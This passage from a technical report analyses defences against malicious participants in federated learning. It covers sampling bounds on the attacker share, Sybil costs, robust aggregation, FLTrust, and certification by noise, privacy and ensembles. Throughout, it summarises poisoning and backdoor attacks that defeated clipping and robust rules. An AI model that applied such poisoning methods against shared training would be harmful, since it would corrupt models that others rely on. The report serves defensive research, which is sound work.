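Experiments with softmax regression on MNIST and a larger neural network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, followed this pattern when participants held very different data. When the data were identically distributed, robust rules beat the weighted average in the network where α_max was 1/3. The paper's claim again covers only label poisoning, and general data poisoning can violate the limit on Δ.

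## How many attackers should the bound assume?

Every bound so far depends on α, the malicious share of the participants whose messages enter the average. The server can't look up α. Even a good estimate of the malicious share among all participants isn't enough, because the server usually averages only a random sample of them, and the share in the sample changes from round to round.

### What sampling does to the share

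Suppose 0.1% of a large population is malicious and the server samples 100 participants per round. The chance that a sample contains no attacker is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so about 9.5% of rounds contain at least one. In those rounds the malicious share is at least 1%, and the maximum shift is at least 0.01Δ, ten times the 0.001Δ implied by the population share.

For plain averaging, this matters less over many rounds. If p is the malicious share of the population, the expected malicious share of a sample is also p. The bound αΔ is proportional to α, so its average over rounds is pΔ for any sample size. In the earlier quadratic example, the expected shift is at most pΔ/μ. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that the number of participants per round had no impact on robustness, which fits this calculation.

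The guarantees of robust aggregation rules fail abruptly as the share of attackers grows. Once attackers make up half of a sample, no rule that relies on the messages alone can guarantee a finite error, and one such round may be enough to ruin the model. If each round samples only one participant, training is safe only if every participant selected is honest. When 1% of the population is malicious, the chance of that over 500 rounds is less than 1%.

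### The chance that attackers reach half of a sample

Let X be the number of attackers in a sample of m participants, each malicious with probability p independently of the others. For any number z above 1, zˣ is at least z^(m/2) whenever X is at least m/2. The chance of this is therefore at most the average of zˣ divided by z^(m/2), which is

(1 − p + pz)^m / z^(m/2).

If p is below one half, the best choice is z = (1 − p)/p. This gives Chernoff's inequality for the case:

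chance that attackers reach half of the sample ≤ (4p(1 − p))^(m/2).

For p = 0.2 and m = 10, the limit is 0.107, while the exact binomial value is about 0.033. The limit also holds when the server draws its sample without repeats from a finite population.

| Malicious share of population | Sample size | Chernoff limit, one round | Binomial value, one round | At least once in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
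| 10% | 10 | 0.6% | 0.16% | 56% |
| 10% | 20 | 0.004% | 0.0007% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 10 | 10.7% | 3.3% | Almost certain |
| 20% | 20 | 1.2% | 0.26% | 73% |
| 20% | 50 | 0.0014% | 0.0002% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 50 | 36% | 9.8% | Almost certain |

*DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a defence against backdoors, gives 1 − (4p(1 − p))^(m/2) as a *lower* bound on the chance that attackers are the majority in a round, where p is the attackers' share of all participants and m is the number sampled. The formula is valid only when p is above one half, but Syros and colleagues apply it to p = 0.4 and m = 20. They get 0.34 and conclude that attackers will be the majority in about a third of rounds. The binomial chance of ten or more attackers is only 0.245, and the chance of a strict majority is 0.13. The formula also approaches 1 as the sample grows, although Syros and colleagues correctly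 write that larger samples make attacker majorities rarer.

Their practical concern is still justified. They point out that the evaluation of FLIP, an earlier defence, used exactly four attackers and six benign participants in every round. With random samples of ten from a population that is 40% malicious, attackers would make up at least half of the sample in 37% of rounds.

### How large must the sample be?

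Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, use the same inequality to choose a sample size. If the server accepts a failure probability q over T rounds, their threshold is

m = ln(4T/q)/D + 2, where D = −½ ln(4p(1 − p)),

with the fraction rounded up. For 15 malicious participants among 150, 500 rounds and q = 1%, this gives 26 participants per round. The robust rule must then tolerate 11 attackers among the 26, or 42%, although only 10% of the population is malicious.

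An exact count requires tolerating fewer attackers. If each round samples 26 of these 150 participants, the chance that any of 500 rounds includes more than nine attackers is about 0.4%, so tolerating nine is enough. Assuming nine attackers among the 26 instead of 11 lowers the smallest robustness coefficient κ that any rule can have from 11/4 = 2.75 to 9/8, or about 1.1.

With larger samples, the malicious share that the rule must tolerate is closer to the share in the population. If 20% of 1,000 participants are malicious, the formula requires sampling 57 participants per round for the same T and q. At 186 per round, the error floor reaches the best possible order, and larger samples can lower it only by a constant factor.

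Allouah and colleagues also looked for the threshold experimentally. They trained a handwriting-recognition model for 500 rounds with 30 malicious participants among 150, using nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 participants per round, so the formula's threshold of 57 was about twice what was needed in this test.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) avoids the problem by having the server store the latest momentum vector from every participant. In each round, the server replaces the sampled participants' vectors, shrinks the others slightly, and applies a robust rule to the whole collection. The malicious share of the collection therefore always equals the malicious share of the population, even in a round where every sampled participant is malicious. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of participants malicious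 and 10% sampled per round, this method was more accurate than the existing methods tested.

It is harder to use with millions of phones. The server must recognise returning participants and see their individual messages, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. The stored vectors also become outdated. In McMahan and colleagues' next-word experiment, which sampled 200 of more than 500,000 participants per round, each participant would update its vector about once every 2,500 rounds.

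### Which shares are realistic?

The best-known estimates come from Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google. They argued in 2021 that attackers in a large production system could control at most about 0.1% of participants if they only corrupted data, and 0.01% if they also had to take over the software that writes the updates. Earlier papers on attacks and robust rules had typically assumed that attackers controlled 20% to 50% of a group of 50 to 100 participants.

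Their argument for assuming a small share of attackers is mainly about cost. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so a 25% share would be 250 million devices. At their figure of roughly $25 per device, that share would cost more than $6 billion, while a 0.01% share would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to break into each device's operating system, avoid anti-abuse checks and keep the attack code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much access could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit share, but could probably control the server too, in which case no bound on the average would help.

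These figures came from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices, and the costs may have changed since. They can't apply to small federations, where one malicious hospital among ten is 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered attacks on such federations unlikely because contracts bind the organisations and professionals maintain their software.

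Later research has mostly kept the high shares of attackers. Allouah and colleagues test 10% and 20%. Otsuka and colleagues use 20%, as do Syros and colleagues. These choices help show when a defence fails, but they aren't evidence of how many attackers a real system has.

A low share of attackers is also not enough by itself to protect a plain average. The accuracy figures given earlier show that even 0.01% of participants can seriously damage it when nothing limits Δ.

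### When the attacker chooses the number

All these estimates assume that each participant is a real device or organisation. If one person can register many fake accounts, the number of attackers depends on that person's budget. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and Raj P V and colleagues classify it as a form of collusion because one attacker controls many participants.

If an account costs c and the attacker spends M, it gets M/c accounts, and its share of the population is

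p = M/(M + cN).

In a system with a million honest participants, an attacker needs about 111,000 accounts to make up 10% of the total. Those accounts cost about $2.8 million at $25 each, or $11,000 at ten cents each. If registration is open, an attacker who keeps adding accounts can bring the malicious share close to 100%, so a bound for such a system should state the price of an account.

The attackers' share can rise further if their devices are available more often than honest ones. Suppose 0.1% of accounts are malicious and always online, while honest phones are available for training 5% of the time. Attackers then make up about 2% of the devices the server can choose from.

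The main technical limit is attestation, in which a device proves to the server that it is genuine and runs unmodified software. This ties each account to a physical device, which raises c. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already block fake accounts, and argue that a provider facing millions of them should improve its attestation before it deploys federated learning. The advice is sensible, but because of that assumption, their 0.1% and 0.01% figures don't apply where attestation is weak. Attestation also can't stop the owner of a genuine phone from feeding it false data.

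### Setting a robust rule for the wrong number

Many robust rules need an estimate, Â, of the number of attackers before they can run. The trimmed mean, for example, discards the Â largest and Â smallest values. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes what happens when Â differs from the true number, A.

If Â is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose three honest participants send 2, 3 and 4, and two attackers each send a million. A trimmed mean with Â = 1 discards the 2 and one of the millions, then averages 3, 4 and the other million to get about 333,000. Chen and colleagues also construct a training problem in which the loss grows without limit for every fixed step size. Their theorems show only that some rules fail this way. The median and the geometric median don't use Â, so they tolerate any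 minority of attackers.

If Â is too high, the error stays bounded but its guaranteed limit rises. For Â ≥ A, any rule that tolerates Â attackers has a coefficient of at least

κ ≥ Â/(n − A − Â).

The proof extends the earlier example with zeros and ones. Suppose Â participants send 1 and the rest send 0. The rule has to return 0, since the participants at 1 might all be attackers. But if the A actual attackers are all among the zeros, the honest mean is Â/(n − A) and the honest spread is Â(n − A − Â)/(n − A)². Dividing the squared error by the spread gives the bound. ∎

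Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing achieves κ = 84Â/(n − A − Â), so the bound has the right order. For training, the lower bound on the squared gradient is ÂG²/(n − A − Â), where G² limits the spread among honest participants, and the upper bound is 90κG². The upper bound can therefore be up to 90 × 84 = 7,560 times the lower. The formulas show how the error floor grows with Â but give little indication of its size.

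Sampling makes some overestimation unavoidable. In the example with 26 participants per round, a typical round has about three attackers, but the rule must tolerate 11. The lower bound on κ in a typical round is then 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with 3/20, or 0.15, if the rule were set for exactly three.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 participants. They compared having no malicious participants with having four that sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

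| Rule set for (Â) | No attackers, uneven data | No attackers, even data | Four attackers, uneven data | Four attackers, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With four attackers, setting Â one too low reduced accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, while setting it three too high reduced it by 2 to 11. This favours a high estimate if attacks are likely. But when nobody attacked and the data were uneven, even Â = 3 reduced accuracy by 14 points.

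With uneven data and Â = 4, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none, even though the lower bound on κ rises with A. The attackers' random noise probably fills many of the extreme positions that the rule discards, so more honest values survive. Attackers who sent less extreme values would not have this effect.

### Guarantees without an honest majority

The limit of one half applies when the server has only the participants' messages. If the server also has its own trusted data, that data can help it tell which group is honest.

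In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server trains on a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and uses the resulting update as a reference. It rescales and weights the participants' updates using this reference before averaging them, as in *PRoVeFL*, described earlier. Each weight is the cosine of the angle between the participant's update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. With fewer than 100 root examples and 40% to 60% of participants malicious, the models were about as accurate as those trained by plain averaging without an attack.

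The theorem bounds the final model's distance from the best one "for an arbitrary number of malicious clients". It assumes that participants take one local step per round, that the expected loss is strongly convex, and that the root data and every participant's data are independent samples from the same distribution. The error floor is proportional to √(d/R), where d is the number of parameters and R the number of root examples, so halving it takes four times as many root examples.

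As printed, the theorem is too strong. Consider a model with two parameters whose loss is half its squared distance from (0, 0), and suppose the root data contain no noise. The model is at (1, 0), so the server's reference update is (−1, 0). If all participants are malicious and send (−0.01, 1), their update has a slightly positive cosine with the reference update, so the server accepts it almost unchanged. With a step size of 0.05, the model moves to about (0.9995, 0.05), which is farther from the minimum than before. According to the theorem, the distance should have fallen by about 3%.

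A weaker guarantee does hold if some participants are honest and their updates match the reference. Each honest update then has a weight of 1, and attackers lose weight as they turn away from the reference. With k = N/A, the average keeps at least

2(√(k² + k) − k)

of the reference's length in the reference's direction. This is 0.77 when 60% of participants are malicious and 0.48 when 90% are. Attackers can therefore slow training, but they can't reverse it if the steps are small enough. Both this formula and the counterexample are original calculations.

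The guarantee weakens when honest updates differ from the reference, but Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works if the root data don't diverge too much from the overall training data. An update that points in the same direction as the reference may also still be malicious. Syros and colleagues report that FLTrust struggled to detect backdoor attacks whose updates deviated only slightly from the expected pattern.

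Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, judge the returned models by their loss on the server's trusted data. The server splits the losses into a low group and a high group and averages the models in the low group. Their supporting argument covers a simpler version that keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Let δ be the largest possible gap, over all models, between the loss on the trusted data and the true expected loss. The selected model does at least as well on the trusted data as any honest model. Converting from true loss to measured loss and back costs at most δ each time, so

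true loss of the selected model ≤ average true loss of the honest models + 2δ.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of attackers, and it holds with only one honest participant. It depends instead on δ, which has to cover any model an attacker might send. For a loss without a maximum, such as squared error, δ can be infinite unless the server restricts the models it accepts. There must also be enough trusted data, with enough variety, that no model can do well on it but badly on fresh examples. A thousand examples are enough to measure a 10% error rate to within about one percentage point if the model was chosen in advance, but the estimate is less reliable if an attacker fitted the model to those examples.

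The argument doesn't directly apply to the version that averages the low-loss group, because that group may include malicious models and averaging good neural networks can produce a bad one. Kritharakis and colleagues tested this version with ten participants, five of them malicious. When the attackers mislabelled their data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.9%, compared with 31.8% for plain averaging and 67.0% for the same method without an attack. The trimmed mean reached 33.2%, but it was set to allow for only two attackers.

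These conditions favoured the method. All participants had similar data and took part in every round, and the server had about 5,000 trusted images, as many as each participant had. A server with that much data could train a model alone, so a full comparison would include that model's accuracy. If participants' data differ, the trusted data must represent all of them. Otherwise, an honest hospital with unusual patients may return a model with a high loss on the server's examples. The server will then discard that model along with the attackers' models.

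## What does a bound on the shift say about the model's predictions?

If the average loss is smooth, with a curvature of at most L, a limit on the shift also limits the loss. Let g be the length of the gradient at the honest model, the one that honest behaviour would have produced. Moving that model a distance s raises the loss by at most

gs + Ls²/2.

The first term is the steepest slope at the starting point times the distance, and the second allows for the slope increasing along the way. In the earlier quadratic example with a malicious share of 5%, L was 0.1 and the shift could not exceed 0.5. If honest training would have reached the minimum, g is zero and the loss rises by at most 0.1 × 0.5²/2 = 0.0125. Halving the malicious share halves the largest possible shift, so it cuts the maximum rise in loss to a quarter.

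The limit is much less useful when the curvature is high. With L = 100, the same shift could raise the loss by 12.5. For comparison, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of 2.3 under the usual definition, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class.

### Why a small rise in loss can hide a backdoor

The bound limits the average rise in loss, so attackers can concentrate the damage on a few inputs. Suppose the honest model gives the right class a probability of 0.9. An attacked model can get the answer wrong only if that probability falls to 0.5 or below, which raises the loss on that input by at least ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the loss on other inputs stays the same, an average rise of 0.0125 is enough to make the model wrong on about 2% of inputs.

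The limit does not apply to inputs that never occur in honest data. In the earlier two-parameter model, where the second input is always zero in honest data, moving the second parameter by 0.5 changes no predictions or losses on that data, but it changes the output by 10 for an input whose second entry is 20. Backdoors work on inputs like this, which the attacker can recognise and the defender has never seen.

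For a linear classifier, a small enough shift does guarantee that a given prediction stays the same. Such a model scores each class by multiplying the input x by that class's parameters. A shift of length s changes the difference between two classes' parameters by at most √2 × s, so the prediction is safe if

s < M/(√2 × length of x),

where M is the leading class's margin over the runner-up. With a margin of 3 and an input of length 10, s has to stay below 0.21. In a deep network, later layers can magnify a small change in an earlier one, so a limit of this kind can be far too small to be useful. This is why Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, argue that robust rules can bound the change in a model's parameters without guaranteeing any of its predictions.

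### What experiments show about backdoors

Early results suggested that clipping and a low share of malicious participants might be enough to protect a model's predictions. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a digit classifier on handwriting from 3,383 people, with 30 participants per round. The attackers tried to make the model classify certain writers' sevens as ones, and honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of those same sevens. The attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious participants and declined once that share fell below 1%.

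With one attacker in every round, a clipping threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so few needed clipping. A threshold of 5 was too loose to stop the backdoor on its own, but adding a little random noise to the model made up for much of the difference. If participants have equal weights, these thresholds limit the shift in one round to 0.20 and 0.33, respectively. Sun and colleagues warned that more effective attacks might be possible within the limit.

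Later work confirmed that warning. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants and gave the attackers full knowledge of the server's rule and of every honest update. A single attacker defeated clipping at every threshold that still allowed the model to learn. On average over three runs, the backdoor worked on 90.5% of images containing its trigger, and accuracy on ordinary images was 87.9%.

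One attacker among 20 can shift a clipped average by at most 0.1C per round, so a small multiple of C was enough for an almost complete backdoor. The malicious share, 5%, was not much higher than the 3.3% in the 2019 experiment. But the network, the task and the attackers' knowledge all differed, so the two results don't show which difference mattered most.

The same attackers also defeated several robust rules. A defence that combined a robust rule with fine-tuning worked better against them. In fine-tuning, the server trains the global model further on 2,000 clean images of its own. This table includes FLAME, the earlier defence that groups updates by direction before clipping them, and Multi-Metrics, which scores updates by several measures of distance.

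| Defence | Attackers needed to break it, of 20 | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| Clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% |
| Clipping and fine-tuning | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| FLAME and fine-tuning | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum and fine-tuning | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
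| Multi-Metrics and fine-tuning | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

Fenaux and colleagues tested no more than eight attackers. They treat an attack success rate below 50% as safe, which is generous, since in the bottom row more than a third of triggered images still produced the attacker's answer. Their results support combining defences but don't prove that a stronger attack would fail.

Backdoor success depends on the number of attackers, as the basic bound would suggest. As part of a study with 875 training runs, *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) compared one attacker with several attackers using the same trigger. Adding attackers raised backdoor success for every random seed in all 30 settings, by averages of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. This wide range shows that the malicious share alone is a poor predictor of backdoor success.

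### Adding noise to the model

A guarantee about predictions usually comes as a certificate, which is a proof that the model would have given the same answer to a particular input without the attack. One way to obtain a certificate is to let many noisy copies of the model vote. The server adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter of each copy. If the shift is small compared with σ, noisy copies of the honest and attacked models are hard to tell apart, so their votes are similar.

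The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. For the two sets of noisy copies, it is s²/(2σ²). Suppose the leading class receives a share v₁ of the votes and the runner-up v₂. The smallest divergence that could produce a tie comes from changing both shares to √(v₁v₂) and then rescaling all the shares to add up to one. Before rescaling, they add up to 1 − (√v₁ − √v₂)², and the divergence is minus the logarithm of that total. The prediction is therefore safe if

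s²/(2σ²) < E, where E = −ln(1 − (√v₁ − √v₂)²).

If v₁ is 0.7 and v₂ is 0.1, E is about 0.316 and the shift has to stay below 0.79σ. Suppose σ is 0.01, which makes the limit 0.0079, and 1,000 participants contribute equally to one round, with updates clipped to length 1. Three attackers can move the average by at most 0.006, which is safe, but four can move it by up to 0.008, just over the limit.

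In *CRFL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a training method on this idea. After averaging, the server shrinks the global model to length ρ if it is longer, adds noise and sends the result to the participants. After the last round, it makes the noisy copies that vote.

Their theorem covers attackers who alter training examples and may also scale up their updates. For attacker i, let pᵢ be its weight and dᵢ the length of the change it makes to each poisoned example. Let hᵢ be the product of its scale factor, number of local steps, step size and the poisoned fraction of each batch. If changing an example by one unit changes its gradient by at most J, the condition for an unchanged prediction is

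A × [(p₁h₁d₁)² + … + (p_A h_A d_A)²] ≤ Eσ²/(2J²P),

where P, which is at most 1, describes how far the attack's influence fades in later rounds. When all attackers are alike, the condition becomes

d ≤ σ√(E/(2P)) / (αhJ).

The largest change the theorem can certify is therefore inversely proportional to the malicious share. Adding benign participants helps because it lowers the attackers' weights. But h includes choices the attackers make, such as the scale factor, so the server has to assume or enforce a limit on it.

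The theorem also assumes that the loss is smooth and convex, and that each attacker attacks only once, in the same round as the others. Xie and colleagues suggest extending it to regular attacks by analysing one period at a time.

Each honest round after the attack multiplies the fading factor P by the probability that a normally distributed value lies within ρ/σ standard deviations of its mean. When ρ equals σ, this probability is 0.68, so the attack's influence fades quickly. When ρ is 5σ, it is 0.9999994, and even 1,000 rounds make almost no difference. But fast fading requires too much noise. A linear digit classifier for images of 784 pixels has 7,850 parameters, so the noise vector's typical length is about 89σ. If ρ equals σ, the noise is typically at least about 89 times as long as the model. In theory, the certified change grows without limit as the number of honest rounds increases,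 but in the experiments more rounds did not increase the largest certified change.

A check made for this report suggests that the printed condition is too loose in two cases. In one, attackers leave their data unchanged but multiply their honest updates by 50. Every dᵢ is then zero, so the condition holds even though the average has moved. The theorem is valid in this case only if the honest run used for comparison includes the same multiplication.

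The other problem is that σ in the condition is the noise added in the attacked round, while the voting copies of a single trained model differ only in the noise added at the end. If that final noise is tiny, nearly all the copies agree, E becomes very large and the condition certifies almost anything. For a convex loss, we can avoid this by using the final noise as σ in the simpler condition s²/(2σ²) < E. This works because honest rounds with the same random draws can't push the two models further apart, so the final shift is no larger than the original one.

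The experiments used linear classifiers on handwritten digits, a larger handwriting dataset and loan records, with 1,000 noisy copies each. The certified changes became smaller as the number of attackers rose. The certified changes became much larger when the server replaced plain averaging with a rule based on the geometric median, which gave the attackers very little weight.

Repeated attacks are harder to certify. If the server adds fresh noise every round and attackers can shift each round's average by at most s, the total divergence over T attacked rounds is at most Ts²/(2σ²). This holds even for neural networks, whereas the earlier bound without noise could grow exponentially. The largest malicious share that the certificate covers falls in proportion to 1/√T. The voting models must also come from separate training runs, so that the vote reflects the noise from every round.

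### Using privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much one participant can change the probability of any outcome of training. It is usually used to stop outsiders from learning about a participant's data, but Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, use it to limit what attackers can do. In the method they study, the server clips every update, adds random noise to the sum and divides by the number of participants in the round.

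Training has privacy level ε if changing one participant's contribution multiplies the probability of any set of possible final models by at most e^ε, apart from a small additive term, ζ. With k attackers, the limit applies k times, so the factor is at most e^(kε). The privacy calculation covers every round, so this bound holds even if the attackers take part throughout training and send whatever they like.

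For a given input, let F_A and F_B be the expected scores of the leading class and the runner-up, averaged over the randomness of honest training. Ignoring ζ, k attackers can lower the leading score to e^(−kε)F_A at worst and raise the other to e^(kε)F_B. The leading class stays ahead if

e^(−kε)F_A > e^(kε)F_B,

which rearranges to

k < ln(F_A/F_B)/(2ε).

With scores of 0.9 and 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.89, so the prediction tolerates two attackers. It would tolerate 14 with ε = 0.1 and none with ε = 2. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate and brings the two scores closer together.

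The same factor also limits backdoors directly. Suppose honest training would give the attackers' chosen class an expected score of 1% on an image containing the backdoor trigger. With ε = 0.5, two attackers can raise that score to at most 2.7%, and five can raise it to at most about 12%. With ten attackers, the factor is 148, so the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the score.

Including the additive term changes the condition to

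k < (1/(2ε)) × ln[(F_A(e^ε − 1) + ζ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + ζ)].

This allows only a limited number of attackers, even for a perfectly confident model with scores of 1 and 0. In Xie and colleagues' experiment on telling handwritten zeros from ones, ε was about 0.63 and ζ was 0.0029, which gives a maximum of 4.5 attackers. They could certify about four attackers among 200 participants, with 97% accuracy when nobody attacked. More confident predictions could not have raised that number unless the privacy settings also changed.

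All these formulas depend on the number of attackers, k, rather than their share of the group. This is because k attackers can shift the average of m clipped updates by at most 2kC/m, and the noise in the average is also proportional to C/m, so adding participants shrinks both by the same factor. Adding participants still helps indirectly, because less noise in the average allows a more accurate model, and the privacy guarantee is stronger when the server selects each participant less often.

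A fake participant adds one contribution, while taking over an honest participant removes one and adds another. If the server calculated ε only for adding or removing a participant, each takeover counts as two changes. The limit of 2.89 in the example then allows two fake participants but only one takeover.

The server has to be trustworthy, because it does the clipping and adds the noise. It also has to estimate the expected scores, which takes a lot of computation. Xie and colleagues averaged the outputs of 1,000 models trained with this method. They note that this multiplies the privacy loss by the number of models, so if each model has ε = 0.63, the total ε is 630, which is too high to protect anyone's privacy. The certificate still uses the ε of a single model.

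Harder tasks needed stronger privacy, meaning a smaller ε, to certify predictions against the most attackers. The best ε was about 0.15 for distinguishing aeroplanes from birds and about 0.22 for classifying the sentiment of tweets. When participants' data were more varied, the model was less confident and its predictions could be certified against fewer attackers.

### Voting among separately trained models

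With an ensemble, the server doesn't need to limit updates or add noise. In Cao and colleagues' version, the server trains many models, each with a random subset of participants, and the models vote on every prediction. The analysis assumes that one attacker is enough to control a model, so the attackers' influence depends only on how many models include at least one of them.

Suppose A of n participants are malicious and each subset has m members. The first member is honest with probability (n − A)/n, the next with probability (n − A − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. The share of all possible subsets that contain at least one attacker is therefore

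1 − [(n − A)/n] × [(n − A − 1)/(n − 1)] × … × [(n − A − m + 1)/(n − m + 1)],

or roughly 1 − (1 − α)^m when n is much larger than m. With 20 attackers among 1,000 participants and subsets of ten, it is about 18.4%. In the worst case, every model with an attacker switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two votes. The prediction is safe if the lead is more than twice the share of models with an attacker, or about 37 percentage points here.

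In the experiment with these numbers, 500 models were enough to certify 88% accuracy on MNIST, meaning that the ensemble classified at least 88% of ordinary test images correctly whatever the 20 attackers did. The chance that any certificate was wrong was at most 0.1%. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero with even one attacker. Without attackers, though, the single model was more accurate because it learned from everyone's data.

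The formula also gives the number of attackers an ensemble can withstand. Even if all the models trained without attackers agree, their prediction is guaranteed to win only if fewer than half the subsets contain an attacker. For 1,000 participants, that allows at most 66 attackers with subsets of 10, 33 with subsets of 20, and 13 with subsets of 50. Larger subsets produce better models, but each attacker can influence more of them.

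Training only some of the possible subsets lowers the ceiling further, because the server has to allow for error in its estimate of the votes. With 500 models and the confidence level used in the experiment, the ceiling falls from 66 to 60. Cao and colleagues found that certified accuracy reached zero at 61 attackers, as this calculation predicts. They also proved that certifying predictions against more attackers from the same information about the votes requires an assumption about how the individual models learn.

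In a test with motion data from 30 smartphone users, the server could train a model for each of the 435 possible pairs, so there was no estimation error. The certificate still failed completely with nine attackers, because more than half of the pairs then included at least one.

A more recent design puts every participant in exactly one group. Each attacker can then affect only one model, so the correct class keeps its lead if it starts at least 2A votes ahead, after allowing for ties. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) improves this method for participants with very different data. In its tests, each of 100 participants held images from only two of ten classes. Random groups sometimes lack whole classes, and the resulting models predict poorly. *CARVY-FL* compares participants' updates after one pass through their data, estimates which participants have similar data, and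 spreads them across different groups.

With 50 MNIST images per participant, this usually gave 20 groups of five and kept certified accuracy above 80% with up to five attackers, compared with two for random grouping. On clothing images, *CARVY-FL* tolerated up to about twice as many attackers as random grouping at a comparable certified accuracy, although the results varied more when its estimate of the groups was wrong.

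However, the grouping step weakens the guarantee. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate its first update to influence which cluster the server puts it in. Since the server compares all the updates with each other, one false update might also move honest participants between clusters and so change several models at once. The required lead of 2A votes covers only attacks on training after the groups are fixed. Random grouping based on fixed identities doesn't have this problem.

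### Comparing the guarantees

The methods offer protection against different attacks, so the numbers of attackers in their experiments aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Attacks covered | Effect of more attackers | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRFL* | Limited changes to data, all in one round | Certified change falls as 1/α | One trained model and 1,000 noisy copies |
| Privacy for whole participants | Any behaviour in any round | Possible change in probability grows as e^(kε) | 1,000 trained models in the experiments |
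| Random subsets | Any behaviour in any round | Share of affected models is about 1 − (1 − α)^m | 500 trained models |
| Separate groups | Any behaviour after grouping | One affected model per attacker | About 20 trained models |

Training many models can add less work for participants than the number of models suggests. In the MNIST experiment with random subsets, ten of the 1,000 participants trained each of the 500 models. Each participant therefore helped train five models on average, which took about five times as much work as training one model with everybody for the same number of rounds. With separate groups, each participant trains only one model, and *CARVY-FL* adds one extra pass through the participant's data. But the server still has to store every model, and each prediction requires running all of them.

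Certified accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't automatically extend to backdoors. Adding a trigger to an image makes it a different input, and an ensemble protects that input only if the honest models' votes on it have a large enough lead. If the trigger hardly affects an honest model, the lead may be about the same as for the original image. For a rare kind of input on which the honest models' votes are already split, there may be no certificate.

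In very large systems, methods that depend on the share of malicious participants work better than those that depend on their number. If attackers control 0.01% of a keyboard app's billion installations, as the earlier estimate suggested they might, they have 100,000 devices. For the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.05, the privacy condition would then require an ε of about 0.000014. An ensemble that used 1,000 random participants for each model would have an attacker in only about 9.5% of its models, so a lead of just over 19 percentage points would make a prediction safe.
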